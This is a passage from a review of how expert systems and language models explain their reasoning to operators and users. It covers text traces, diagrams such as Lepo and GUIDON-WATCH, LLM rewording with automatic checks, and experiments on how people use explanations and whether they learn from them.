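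People may also need different kinds of explanation, which a single scale of detail cannot provide. Huuskonen cites research by Paris, who found that experts tend to look for how something is structured, while novices want to understand what it does.

Showing too much detail is usually a less serious error than showing too little. Readers can see when there is too much and skip some of it, but they may not notice when steps are missing, because the program joins the remaining steps so that they still read smoothly.

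Suppose the plant has shut down the equipment the pump supplies. Flow is low only because nothing is drawing water, and the pump vibrates because it is running far below its normal output. Rule 1 then gives the false conclusion that the pump is underperforming. A technician who knows about the shutdown would reject it immediately.

Suppose the program omits this step because it is rated too simple to mention. The explanation becomes, "The bearing is worn, because flow is low, the valve is open and vibration is high." All three readings are true, and the only mistake is in the omitted step. Wallis and Shortliffe's method always prints the ends of a chain, so it should keep the readings visible and help with the stuck valve, but it can still omit the conclusions in between.

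Better ratings would not fully solve this problem, because the builder sets them in advance and the faulty step varies from case to case. A safer design would mark each gap, for example with "1 step hidden", and let the operator open it with a single action. It could also always show steps that depend on an uncertain or missing reading.

### Using a language model to reword the trace

The developers of VICE gave up their three levels because someone had to write and maintain the text for each one. A language model could turn the same trace into a long or short explanation on request. *Please, Vadalog, tell me why* (Baldazzi, 2024) describes an early version of this idea, in which Llama 2-70B answers "why" questions using the record of derivations from the rule engine Vadalog.

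Since a model can add or drop facts, its role needs limits. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends that the rules make every decision, and that the program treat the model's text as data and never run model-written rules without checking them.

#### A test with simulated plant incidents

Klymenko (2026) applied this division of labour to industrial monitoring in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*. When a reading departs from its expected value, detectors determine whether the process has changed, the instrument is faulty or something has corrupted the data in transit. The detectors are statistical tests combined by fixed logic rather than a traditional expert system, but they produce a similar record of evidence.

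The language model receives the decision, the evidence and a list of permitted next checks, and writes a short explanation. The operator sees it only if it passes six automatic tests:

1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in the explanation appears in the facts, allowing for rounding.
4. The recommended check is one of those permitted for that cause.
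5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. The explanation is no longer than 80 words.

If the reply fails any test, or the model doesn't respond, the operator sees a fixed template instead.

Klymenko tested four small models on 260 simulated incidents, running one of them in two software frameworks. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because of a missing bracket. Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted explanations by hand and found 46 faithful to the evidence. The four unfaithful ones all came from the same model, and three of them described an increase in random noise as a constant error in the reading.

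The test for numbers also missed an error in two explanations. They stated that a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds. That number was in the facts, but it was the time between the first alarm and the detectors' decision.

An explanation could also be faithful but uninformative. The smallest model took about a quarter of a second, but only 14% of its explanations included a measurement from the evidence. Many of the others only restated the definition of the cause, which gives an operator nothing to check. The largest model included a measurement in 65% of its explanations but took about 15 seconds. Klymenko suggests showing the template immediately and replacing it when the better explanation is ready.

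#### When the original decision is wrong

The detectors chose the wrong cause in 26 of the 260 incidents. The tests required explanations to be faithful to the detectors' conclusions, so every accepted explanation of these incidents repeated the wrong cause and gave the operator a fluent argument for believing it.

Allowing these models to overrule the detectors would have reduced accuracy. When Klymenko gave them the same evidence and asked them to choose the cause, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. The model that corrected the most errors fixed 9 of the detectors' 26 mistakes, but it gave a different answer in 89 of the 234 incidents that the detectors had got right.

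All four models Klymenko tested were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do.

#### Omissions and long chains

Klymenko's tests check what an explanation contains but not whether it leaves out an important fact. Colombo and Ceri (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, warn that explanations from language models may omit critical information. Their method analyses a set of business rules in advance to identify the patterns of reasoning the rules can produce, then generates explanations from these patterns. They report that these explanations are as good as those from language models and are guaranteed to be correct and complete. A complete explanation can still be too long for an operator.

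*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a program for exploring arguments that also uses templates for its trace. A language model answers questions and translates users' requests into formal rules. The interface shows which text came from the model, so readers can tell the program's own reasoning from the model's comments on it.

Shortening a text makes omissions harder to avoid. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite a robot's wordy comparisons of how it had carried out a task. The new versions were shorter and clearer but kept the meaning, according to automatic measures of length, readability and similarity of meaning. However, a similarity score covers the whole text, so it may barely change if one decisive fact disappears.

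Language models also have more trouble with complicated reasoning. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested how well they could extract, simplify and explain proofs written in a formal language for describing concepts. Their performance depended more on the complexity of the logic than on whether the input was in formal notation or plain English, and irrelevant or missing information made it substantially worse. A plant operator may need the most help in these conditions, when a long chain of rules depends on faulty or missing readings.

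Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) suggest another way to check explanations, in their case explanations of welfare benefit decisions. A language model translates the legal rules on eligibility into a formal version, and a logic program then tests whether the explanation given to an applicant complies with them. This could catch an explanation that contradicts the law, but if the model mistranslates a rule, the check will use the mistranslation.

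#### Tests with readers

Some of these tools are meant for people without training in the subject. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code Demos* describes one from PolicyEngine. Its rule engine calculates taxes and benefits, and a language model explains the results and lets users explore "what-if" scenarios. The page calls the results promising, but a clear explanation may not help an applicant notice that the system used the wrong income.

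In *Rule2Text* (2025), human evaluators rated how accurately and clearly language models explained individual rules. The ratings were encouraging, although complex rules remained difficult. The models did best when the prompt told them to reason step by step and specified what type of thing each variable stood for. But each explanation covered only one rule, and the evaluators did not have to decide whether to act on advice.

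Only Klymenko, who built the system, rated the explanations of plant incidents. Operators have not yet rated them, so it is unknown whether operators would find them useful or notice the 26 wrong decisions.

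## Drawing the reasoning as trees and diagrams

A written explanation presents one step after another, but rules rarely form a single chain, because one reading may support several conclusions and a conclusion may depend on several rules. A diagram can show these connections directly. Designers have drawn them as trees, as logic circuits and as marks on the display that operators already use to run the plant.

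### The pump trace as a tree

The pump system's reasoning makes a small tree. The advice is at the top, and each item depends on the items indented below it:

- Reduce load and call maintenance (Rule 3)
  - The bearing is worn (Rule 2)
    - The pump is underperforming (Rule 1)
      - Flow is low (entered)
      - The valve is open (entered)
    - Vibration is high (entered)

On a screen, each item would be a box, with lines joining it to the boxes below. A technician who knows that the valve has stuck half shut can find its box and follow the line up to the advice. In the written version, the technician has to notice that "the pump is underperforming" appears first as a conclusion and later as a condition. This is quick with three rules, but with thirty, matching the phrases could take most of the effort. The tree also shows vibration on a separate branch, so the vibration reading may be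 sound even if the valve reading is false.

However, a plain tree doesn't show whether a conclusion requires all the boxes below it or just one, which text makes clear with "and" or "or". Rule 1 requires both of its conditions, so the false valve reading alone defeats it. If the two boxes stood for separate rules, the low flow could still support the conclusion. The tree also omits the order in which the system asked its questions, each rule's strength and the reason behind each rule. Like the text, it leaves out causes that no rule mentions, such as a blocked intake.

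### From a list of rules to a picture

A program can draw such a tree without any information about pumps, because the conclusion of one rule appears as a condition in another. People who built rule bases used to draw these links by hand. Rappaport and Gouyet's patent, *Dynamic, interactive display system for a knowledge base*, describes a way to automate this. The user selects an item and asks what leads to it or what follows from it. The program finds the rules that mention the item and draws them in empty space on the screen. For example, selecting "the bearing is worn" would bring up either Rule 2 and its conditions or the advice in Rule 3, depending on the question. The user can then continue from any of the new items.

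This picture shows the links that the rules allow, whether or not the system used them in a particular case. To explain a case, the program also has to mark what happened. Jones's *Graphical interfaces for knowledge engineering* describes how KEE, a commercial tool for building expert systems, highlighted the rules it was evaluating and put ticks and crosses on the conditions and conclusions it had already dealt with.

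KEE's rule graph was for rule builders, but its crosses could also help an operator. If a technician expected a warning but the pump's vibration was normal, a cross on the vibration condition of Rule 2 would show where the reasoning had stopped.

### Watching a diagnosis in GUIDON-WATCH

In *GUIDON-WATCH*, Richer and Clancey (1985) describe a display for NEOMYCIN, the successor to MYCIN that stored its strategy separately from its medical facts. Medical students and programmers could use the display to follow a diagnosis as it developed. The screen was black and white, so the program marked changes with boxes, bold type and grey shading.

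In the example consultation, a 42-year-old woman has had a headache for ten days, with a stiff neck and nausea. One window shows a tree of diseases, from broad categories down to specific infections:

1. When NEOMYCIN starts to consider a disease, the name flashes and a box appears around it.
2. When the evidence for a disease changes, the program prints its new certainty below the name. Evidence for meningitis also raises a second, cumulative figure for infection in general, because meningitis is a type of infection.
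3. When NEOMYCIN stops considering a disease, the box becomes fainter but stays on the screen.

A physician can therefore see at a glance which diseases the program has considered. Finding this out from MYCIN would have taken a series of typed questions.

Another window lists everything that could count as evidence for one disease. Present findings and successful rules are in bold, absent findings and failed rules are in grey, and anything NEOMYCIN has not yet investigated is in ordinary type. Unlike MYCIN's HOW command, the window shows failed rules. It also separates evidence against a disease from evidence not yet looked for.

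Three more windows show the strategy as a list of current tasks, a tree of all the tasks so far, and a table of each time the program carried out a particular task. The list can show why NEOMYCIN asks whether this patient is a compromised host. The program is testing for tuberculous meningitis, and one of its rules depends on whether she has been taking steroids, so it asks the broader question first.

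Richer and Clancey found these three windows very useful for programmers, but expected medical students to need some instruction first. The windows resemble a record of a program's procedures, and many of the task names are uncommon in medicine. Several users found the interface as a whole easy to use, but those who did not know NEOMYCIN had trouble seeing when it would help them. Richer and Clancey were still planning an informal evaluation with students when they wrote the report.

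They also point out that graphics can show only the knowledge a program represents explicitly. A drawing of MYCIN's alcoholism rule would therefore have left out the purpose of its age condition, just as the text did.

### Explaining control logic with Lepo

A logic diagram avoids the tree's confusion between "and" and "or" by using a different symbol, called a gate, for each. Rule 1 becomes an AND gate with two inputs, flow and valve. Its output and the vibration reading go into a second AND gate. If the display highlights every signal that is currently true, the technician can see which conditions hold and which one is preventing a result.

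Engineers already use such diagrams to design industrial automation. Huuskonen developed a prototype called Lepo (Logic Explanation for Process Operators) to explain this automation to the people who work with it. The test cases included paper machinery, pallet conveyors and steel rolling. These were ordinary control programs, not expert systems. Lepo worked as follows:

1. **A filter translates the control program into a network of signals and gates.** For one type of Siemens controller, the filter decodes the binary code itself, because a separate copy of the source code may not match what the controller is running.
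2. **A logger records what happened.** It can save about 1,500 on/off values every 50 milliseconds and keeps them for half an hour.
3. **The user asks about a signal,** such as why it is on or what made it change. Lepo looks up the recorded values and simulates the logic to work out missing ones. It treats a value as unknown if it cannot determine it.
4. **Lepo works backwards through the gates** to the inputs responsible. It lists them as text, with links for further questions. A separate viewer shows the logic diagram with its values changing, and the user can select a signal there to ask about it.

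Huuskonen uses the example of a stopped machine to show the possible levels of detail. A programmer could look at the controller's code, its gates or a diagram of its states. An operator could read that the machine is in the middle of accepting a pallet and is waiting for the signal that one is coming.

The recorded history is long enough to investigate a jammed conveyor but would be too short for the slow processes mentioned earlier, in which a change made on one shift may take effect on the next.

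#### Deciding what to leave out

A single output can depend on a large number of signals, so Lepo used three shortcuts to limit its search:

- It ignored inputs that could not have affected the result. If an OR gate is on, for example, the inputs that are off do not explain why.
- It looked first at inputs that had changed just before the output did.
- It stopped when it reached the state of a sequence, such as "waiting for a pallet", on the assumption that this was enough of an explanation.

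The second shortcut is to assume that a recent change is probably the cause. If the pump's vibration rose a minute ago but the valve has been signalling "open" all day, Lepo would look at the vibration first, even though the conclusion depends just as much on the false valve signal.

Huuskonen acknowledges that the shortcuts can miss an important input, but argues that an approximate answer is better than none and that people take similar shortcuts when they trace logic by hand.

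#### Experience with the prototype

Huuskonen concluded that Lepo made diagnosis faster than tracing the logic by hand, spared users laborious mental simulation and made dependencies easier to see. These conclusions come from developing the prototype and using it to analyse industrial cases. Several companies took part in the research, and one planned to turn Lepo into a product.

The prototype could analyse the on/off logic in a control program, but not the control loops that continuously adjust a quantity such as temperature. Huuskonen worried that users would assume the search was complete and trust Lepo too much, and that staff might lose their diagnostic skills. The thesis recommends that Lepo warn users about the limits of its reasoning, and calls for studies of these risks in working plants.

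### Putting the advice on the process display

Operators might also do without a diagram of the rules. *Expert advice display processing system*, a patent for a display that can use Westinghouse's expert system for nuclear plants, criticises the usual text explanations as "Why? Because. Why? Because..." The expert system instead supplies the highest and lowest values a reading should have, and the display program draws these limits as a bar beside the current reading, on the same scale.

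The patent's main example displays the water level in a steam generator, with its recent history on the left, its current value and the recommended range in the middle, and a prediction on the right. The operator opens or closes a valve to keep the marker within the bar, a task the patent compares to following a moving object in a video game.

The amount of advice increases as conditions get worse:

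| State of the plant | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Normal | The reading is inside a wide bar |
| Moving away from normal | The bar becomes narrower and an alarm message appears |
| Serious | The reading is outside the bar, the prediction crosses the level at which the reactor would shut down automatically, and the display lists actions to take |

The list of actions is necessary because the bars do not show which control to adjust first.

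For the pump, a bar might show that the load is 90% and should be between 50% and 60%. This is more useful than "reduce load" because the technician can see how far to reduce it. However, the system's three rules contain no such figures, so someone would have to add rules to calculate them.

The bar shows only what the system recommends, although according to the patent the operator can "immediately understand the reasoning behind the advice". It would look the same whether the bearing was worn or the system had relied on a false valve reading. For more detail, the operator opens displays of smaller parts of the plant instead of asking about the chain of rules. This suits people who think in terms of equipment, but they may have to work out which reading produced the advice.

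### Rule bases that are too large to draw

Trees grow quickly with depth. If two rules can establish each conclusion and each rule has three conditions, there are 6 conditions one level below the advice, 36 on the next level, then 216 and 1,296. Real rule bases are less regular, and their branches often share facts, so the program has to either draw the same fact several times or run lines across the screen to it. Jones notes that pictures usually take up more space than the text they replace, and cites a warning that large visual programs can look like a "maze of wires".

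One remedy is to draw only the rules that the system used. If one rule in each pair succeeded, the fourth level of this tree would have 81 conditions instead of 1,296. But the tree would omit the failed rules, so it would not show why the system did not reach some other conclusion.

Rappaport and Gouyet's program let users open the network one link at a time and scroll around it. Jones describes a similar way to trace programs in the logic language Prolog, one that could collapse branches into a "long-distance view" and handle thousands of steps. These methods keep the screen readable but, as with hypertext, a technician who doesn't suspect the valve may never open the branch that contains it.

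SemNet, also in Jones's review, showed up to 3,500 elements in three dimensions. Users moved through the structure as if flying a helicopter, and groups of elements opened up as they approached. SemNet was a tool for knowledge engineers, and an operator trying to control a disturbance would hardly have time to explore it.

It may be better to start from a single question, as Lepo does. Huuskonen analysed the control program of a paper-winding machine, which had about 1,500 signals. Nearly 90% of the program's outputs depended on fewer than 80 signals, and almost two-thirds on fewer than 20. On average, an output depended on 44 signals, about half of which the user would not normally need to see. These figures cover only one cycle of the controller, and the number grows when earlier cycles also matter. They still suggest that most explanations need only a small part of the diagram, although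 about 20 signals is a lot for an operator to check in a hurry.

### Testing a hierarchy against a flat display

Diagrams do not always help. Jones cites experiments from the 1970s in which flowcharts did not help programmers of low or intermediate skill to write, correct or modify programs.

Nakatsu and Benbasat (2003), in *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems*, tested a graphical hierarchy of an expert system's rules. Some participants used the hierarchy, while others used a flat interface that contained the same information, so any benefit of the hierarchy could not come from telling people more. Within each group, some participants also received deep explanations, which set out the principles behind the system's recommendations. This 2×2 design can separate the effect of the layout from that of the deep explanations, and can show whether they work better together.

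Participants completed a series of problem-solving tasks. Nakatsu and Benbasat measured their performance and the time they took, and asked them short questions about their preferences. They also used a computer log of every action to reconstruct how each person had approached the problems.

The additional support improved performance on certain tasks, and participants with the appropriate support were more likely to adopt the correct problem-solving strategy. Nakatsu and Benbasat interpret this as "task-technology fit", meaning that a tool helps when it provides what the task requires. In the pump example, a hierarchy should help an operator see which readings the advice depends on, and a deep explanation should help them understand why a worn bearing would reduce the flow.

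Nakatsu's thesis, *Enhancing the explanatory power of intelligent, model-based interfaces*, includes an experiment with the same two factors and explains why a graphical model might help. People who can explore the model are thought to form a more accurate idea of how the system works, and so to become better at solving problems with it. This is valuable, but it differs from noticing that a particular recommendation is wrong. Nakatsu and Benbasat later studied system failures in *Designing intelligent systems to handle system failures* (2006).

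### Drawing a language model's reasoning

Some language models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a second model to divide this text into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarise each phase. They displayed the result either as a set of blocks or as a timeline, and in both, users could open a phase to read the original text.

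They had also tried a diagram of boxes joined by lines, but dropped it after a pilot study with four experts. In long traces, the lines crossed and the diagram was no better than a layout that people could read from left to right or top to bottom.

In the main study, 18 people examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 on three problems: a reading question, a sum and a logic puzzle. Each person used both layouts and the raw text, with a different problem each time:

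| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the reasoning was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the point where the model became confident (out of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right (out of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |
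| Ease of the task (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Perceived workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Almost everyone preferred one of the layouts to the raw text, but neither layout made people significantly faster. People were much better at estimating the amount of checking with the layouts, but this is less impressive because both layouts displayed that figure.

The layouts did not make people better at judging the answers. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores in all three conditions to easy questions that participants could check for themselves. An operator usually can't check an expert system's advice so easily, so the study gives little evidence about whether a diagram would help someone reject a wrong diagnosis.

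A language model's written reasoning also differs in kind from a rule trace. Each line in the pump's tree represents a step the inference engine carried out. If the technician changes "the valve is open" to "the valve is closed" and runs the system again, Rule 1 fails and the advice disappears. A language model generates its reasoning as text, the same way it generates the answer. The text can influence the answer, because the model uses it as input for what comes next, but it does not record the calculations that produced each word. The phrase "let me double-check" does not establish that the model carried out a separate check. Felder and colleagues state that ReTrace takes no position on how accurately the text represents the model's underlying processes.

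The second model can add errors of its own by putting a step in the wrong phase or summarising it badly. Readers can check the summary against the original text, but this only tells them whether it is faithful to what the first model wrote. With a rule trace, they can compare the picture with the rules and facts that produced the advice.

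## Experiments on which explanations people open and what they learn

Most expert systems show an explanation only when the user asks for it, so its value depends on whether anyone opens it. Dhaliwal (1993), in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, observed that developers since MYCIN had taken the need for explanations for granted, without evidence that people used them or benefited from them.

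Researchers have since tested both points, mostly in accounting and finance. Some also asked whether people who work with an expert system learn its subject. This matters because an operator who understands the subject has some basis for doubting the system's advice and can still do the job when the system is unavailable.

### Explanations before and after the advice

Dhaliwal asked 80 novices and experts to make financial judgments under uncertainty with the help of an expert system. The system offered two kinds of explanation. A feedforward explanation gives general information while the user is entering data, before the system has given any advice. A feedback explanation explains a particular piece of advice after the system has given it. In the pump example, "Vibration matters because a worn bearing shakes the pump" would be feedforward, and "The bearing is worn because the pump is underperforming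 and vibration is high" would be feedback. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* takes this distinction from theories of learning, in which people benefit from guidance before a task and information about the result afterwards.

Users could also choose between How, Why and Strategic explanations, which roughly match the trace, justification and strategy explanations described earlier. The Why explanations therefore gave reasons, unlike MYCIN's WHY command, which displayed rules.

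People opened significantly more feedback than feedforward explanations, and significantly more Why and How explanations than Strategic ones. Experts and novices opened a similar proportion of the available explanations but preferred different types. The low demand for Strategic explanations is a little discouraging for systems like NEOMYCIN, whose developers did a lot of work to make them possible. But someone may need to read about a system's plan only once, while each new conclusion can raise another question about why or how.

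#### Agreement and the inverted U

Dhaliwal also found that people opened the most explanations when they agreed moderately with the system, and the fewest when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all.

This makes sense from the user's point of view. A technician who is already sure that the bearing is worn has no reason to ask why the system agrees, and one who is sure that the system is wrong may ignore its advice. But either may be mistaken, and an explanation they open only when undecided cannot correct them. The first might have learned from it that the system was relying on a false valve reading, and the second might have learned of a fact they had overlooked.

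#### Accuracy and perceived usefulness

The explanations that went with better judgments were not the ones that went with a better opinion of the system:

| | Greater use of feedback explanations | Greater use of feedforward explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of judgments** | Higher | No effect |
| **Perceived usefulness** | No effect | Higher |

Among the feedback explanations, Dhaliwal links the Why type in particular to better accuracy. A designer who relied on users' opinions might therefore focus on feedforward explanations and neglect the ones associated with better decisions. This is another reason to be careful with questionnaires such as Teach and Shortliffe's survey of physicians, which can measure only what people think will help them.

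### Making the deeper explanations easier to reach

*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) compared two versions of a financial-analysis system that contained the same information, one with hypertext explanations and the other with conventional linear text. Twenty-six experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on the same realistic problem. Mao logged every request for an explanation and asked participants to think aloud as they worked.

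People who used hypertext made significantly more accurate decisions than those who used linear text, and both novices and experts requested more deep explanations. About 37% of the hypertext group's requests for deep explanations came while they were making a judgment, and the rest while they were looking at the subject in the abstract. "How" explanations made up 42% of the deep explanations the hypertext group requested, compared with about 28% for the linear-text group.

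Experts asked for a much higher percentage of How explanations than novices did, and for lower percentages of Why and Strategic explanations. Experts already know most of the principles of financial analysis, so they may mainly want to see how the system applied them to this company, while novices may need to learn the principles first. Mao's recordings support the view that the two groups used explanations for different purposes. They also showed that people could struggle to understand a recommendation if they lacked the relevant knowledge and could not easily get it, especially when the recommendation involved an unfamiliar concept.

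The two versions contained the same information, so extra information does not explain why the hypertext group did better. This result is more encouraging than the small test at CERN described earlier, in which plain hypertext was no better than a paper manual. But the CERN participants had to find their way around a whole manual, while Mao's could start from a specific recommendation. Mao's experiment used only one problem, so it cannot show whether the same people would accept good advice on one case and reject bad advice on the next.

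### What prompts people to ask

A later analysis of what users said aloud while working with a financial-analysis system found that they asked for explanations when something in its output seemed anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in both how and how much they used explanations, whereas Dhaliwal had found that they differed only in the types they chose.

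Operators need some knowledge to notice an anomaly. Suppose the pump system reports a worn bearing the day after maintenance fitted a new one. A technician who knows about the repair will be surprised and may ask why, but one who has just come back from holiday and hasn't heard about it will see an ordinary diagnosis and have no reason to ask. When explanations appear only on request, people who already suspect a mistake may therefore see them while those who most need a warning do not.

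#### Sharing the work with the system

People may also need an explanation to do their own part of the task. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) reports a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They first solved problems under the system's guidance and could explore the explanations as they worked. Some later problems required cooperation, with both the user and the system contributing to the procedures, constraints and strategies.

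People used more explanations when a problem required cooperation, especially if they had explored the explanations more fully during the guided stage. People who used more explanations in total solved problems better, and there was some evidence that this relationship was stronger for the cooperative problems.

The article connects these results to the "production paradox", which researchers had observed with online help. People busy with a task don't want to stop and learn about the tool, even if learning would help them finish. A system that provides a complete solution gives them little reason to stop, but if they have to supply part of the solution, they can't continue without understanding the rest.

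This fits the earlier studies of human advisers, in which sessions were more successful when the adviser and the user shared control. It is harder to apply in a control room, where an operator dealing with a disturbance may not have time to work out half of the diagnosis, even if doing so would help them understand it better.

#### The cost of opening an explanation

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the research on explanations, most of it on expert systems. They concluded that explanations matter to users in three situations:

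- The user notices something anomalous.
- The user wants to learn.
- The user needs a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem.

People appear not to use explanations if getting them takes too much effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend showing explanations automatically if this doesn't get in the user's way, or else providing them through hypertext links. A technician who has to leave the alarm screen, open a help menu and search for "bearing" will probably not bother. They also recommend making explanations specific to the user's situation, since a general page about bearings wouldn't include the readings from the technician's pump.

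Their advice on content draws on a model of argument by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's model, an argument needs a claim, some data, a warrant that connects the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant. For the pump:

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bearing is worn |
| Data | The pump is underperforming and vibration is high |
| Warrant | Rule 2, which connects these facts to a worn bearing |
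| Backing | A worn bearing lets the shaft run off-centre, which shakes the pump and reduces its output |

A trace explanation supplies the first three parts but usually omits the backing. Gregor and Benbasat expect explanations with adequate justification to be more persuasive and to increase trust, agreement and acceptance. They also report that well-designed explanations have improved performance and learning, which are separate benefits from persuasion and trust. In the blocked-intake case, the explanation would contain all four parts of the argument and the conclusion would still be wrong.

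### Why a correlation with accuracy is not enough

Dhaliwal's experiment and the study of financial planning both found that people who used more explanations performed better. Participants in both studies chose how many to open, so the explanations may not have caused the better performance.

Technicians who open more explanations may judge more cases correctly even if the explanations don't change any of their decisions. For example, twenty technicians might each review ten recommendations from the pump system. Ten careful technicians open eight explanations each and judge nine cases correctly, because they also check the pump itself. The other ten are in a hurry, open two explanations each and judge six cases correctly. The careful technicians might have done just as well without any explanations.

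Someone who already understands a case has a better idea of which explanations are worth opening, so good judgment may lead to more use of explanations rather than the reverse. Measuring experience would only partly solve this, since two accountants with ten years' experience can differ in ability, patience and interest in the experiment.

A correlation can also hide a benefit. People may open more explanations on difficult cases, where they also make more mistakes. If explanations raised accuracy on these cases from 40% to 60%, but people got 90% of the easy cases right without them, opening explanations would be associated with worse decisions.

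Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly deciding who has access to explanations and comparing everyone in the two groups, including those who never open one. Random assignment should spread careful and careless people fairly evenly between the groups. Comparing only the people who chose to read the explanations would bring back the original problem.

The financial planning study varied whether a problem required cooperation, which participants did not choose themselves. This is reasonable evidence that cooperation leads people to use more explanations. But requiring cooperation also changed the problem they were solving, so the study can't isolate how the explanations affected their performance. Mao's comparison of hypertext and linear text comes closer, because the difference in access came from the system. However, it shows the effect of the whole hypertext interface, and part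 of that effect could come from how the links organised the subject.

### What students learned from expert systems

In experiments on learning, researchers usually take the system away at the end and test what people can do alone. They distinguish declarative knowledge (facts, definitions and rules) from procedural knowledge (the ability to apply them). A trainee might know that high vibration can indicate a worn bearing but be unable to diagnose a real pump.

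#### Two experiments in which the system held students back

Murphy randomly assigned 67 senior accounting students to one of three groups. They completed a series of exercises with the help of an expert system with explanations, an expert system without explanations, or a practice aid that was not automated. They then took three tests:

| What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general facts and concepts) | Using an expert system, with or without explanations, harmed performance |
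| Semantic and episodic memory together, in a decision case (episodic memory is memory of particular experiences) | The non-automated group did significantly better than the group with explanations |
| Analogical transfer (applying knowledge to a similar problem) | No significant differences |

The explanations clearly did not make up for the disadvantage of using the system. We can't conclude that they increased that disadvantage, because the second result compares the group that had explanations with the non-automated group, not with the group that used the same system without explanations.

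Murphy and Phillips (1991), in *The effects of expert system use on entry-level accounting expertise*, made a similar comparison with 65 students. Those who worked from a summary of an accounting standard developed more expertise than either group that used an expert system. Explanations made no significant difference. The two experiments have such similar designs and participants that they may not be fully independent evidence.

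A student who works from a summary has to find the relevant rule and decide whether it applies, whereas an expert system does both and the student only has to answer its questions. The system's explanation therefore describes reasoning that the student has not had to attempt, and the student may find it easy to read but also easy to forget.

#### An experiment in which it helped

Eining (1987), in *The Impact of an Expert System as a Decision Aid on Learning*, found a benefit. In this experiment, 191 accounting students judged how well a factory's payroll procedures protected it against error and fraud, on a scale from 0 to 100. The cases varied in 25 respects, such as who was allowed to sign the pay cheques. Eining randomly assigned the students to an expert system with explanations, an expert system without them, a questionnaire of the kind that auditors use, or no aid. The experiment lasted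 five weeks:

1. In the first session, everyone judged five cases without help.
2. In each of the next three sessions, they judged eight cases with their assigned aid. After each one, they saw the judgment of an experienced audit manager.
3. In the last session, they judged the original five cases again, in a different order and without any aid or feedback. They had not known that this test was coming.

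Both expert-system groups were faster and more accurate in the last session than the other two groups. The students without an expert system seem to have kept their ratings near the middle of the scale. This made them agree with each other more but also made them less accurate, since the manager's ratings of the five cases ranged from roughly 25 to 75.

Eining's results may differ from Murphy's because the studies used different comparisons. Murphy and Phillips compared the expert system with a text that set out the rules, while Eining compared it with a questionnaire or unaided practice. Eining also tested students on the same kind of judgment they had practised, rather than on facts and concepts. The system's questions may have taught them which details to look for. The system also gave them a rating to consider before they entered their own. That rating was always the "correct" one, because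 Eining had built the system from the manager's judgments of the same cases.

The experiment provides less evidence about explanations. Students could press a key to open another screen showing the rules behind a rating, but the software could not record whether they did. If students with access to the rules had learned no more than the others, the rules might have been unhelpful, or few students might have read them.

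In Eining's practice sessions, about half of the students saw only the manager's rating after each case, while the rest also saw a statement of the main weakness in the payroll procedures. The statement had no significant effect on any of the measures, so a short reason shown automatically with the right answer does not necessarily teach people more than the answer alone.

### How much to explain, and what kind of knowledge

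Odom and colleagues also used an expert system for evaluating payroll controls, but varied the explanations. These had one of three levels of elaboration and appeared either all at the end of the session, as was traditional, or continuously as the user worked. Each group used one of the six resulting versions of the system.

More elaborate explanations generally led to less declarative learning, particularly when they came at the end. When explanations appeared continuously, extra elaboration helped up to a point, after which people may have been overloaded with information. Neither the amount of elaboration nor the placement of the explanations affected procedural knowledge.

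When a long explanation comes at the end, the reader has to remember which question or reading each part refers to. An explanation beside the relevant question only has to cover one thing. For example, when the pump system requests the vibration reading, it could show a trainee why the reading is needed, instead of adding a paragraph on vibration to the final diagnosis. An experienced technician would soon want to turn these explanations off.

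Smedley and colleagues built eight versions of an expert system and tried them with 294 accounting students to test which kind of knowledge an explanation should contain. The design followed ACT-R, psychologist John Anderson's theory of skill, in which people first learn facts about a task and then convert them into rules for carrying it out.

Explanations that supplied declarative knowledge helped somewhat with declarative learning and strongly improved procedural knowledge. Explanations intended to teach procedures directly did not improve procedural knowledge. This is a problem for trace explanations, which mostly show the steps the system took. Students seem to have gained more from the facts they needed to work out the steps themselves.

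These results do not fully agree with those of Odom and colleagues, who found no effect on procedural knowledge. However, Odom and colleagues varied how much the explanations elaborated and when they appeared, whereas Smedley and colleagues varied the kind of knowledge the explanations contained. Adding text to an explanation may do little if the text contains the wrong kind of information.

### Losing skills, or never gaining them

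The effects of a system in a workplace can build up over years. Experienced people can lose abilities they no longer use, and newcomers may never develop them because the system does the work. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reviews evidence of both kinds of deskilling.

One company's finance department introduced a system that took over part of its tax planning. When the company stopped using the system a few years later, the employees who used to do this work could no longer do it properly. In another study, Dowling and colleagues found that auditors from firms with highly restrictive software were worse at identifying risks without it than auditors from firms with less restrictive software. The firms may also differ in whom they hire and how they train them, which could explain some of the gap.

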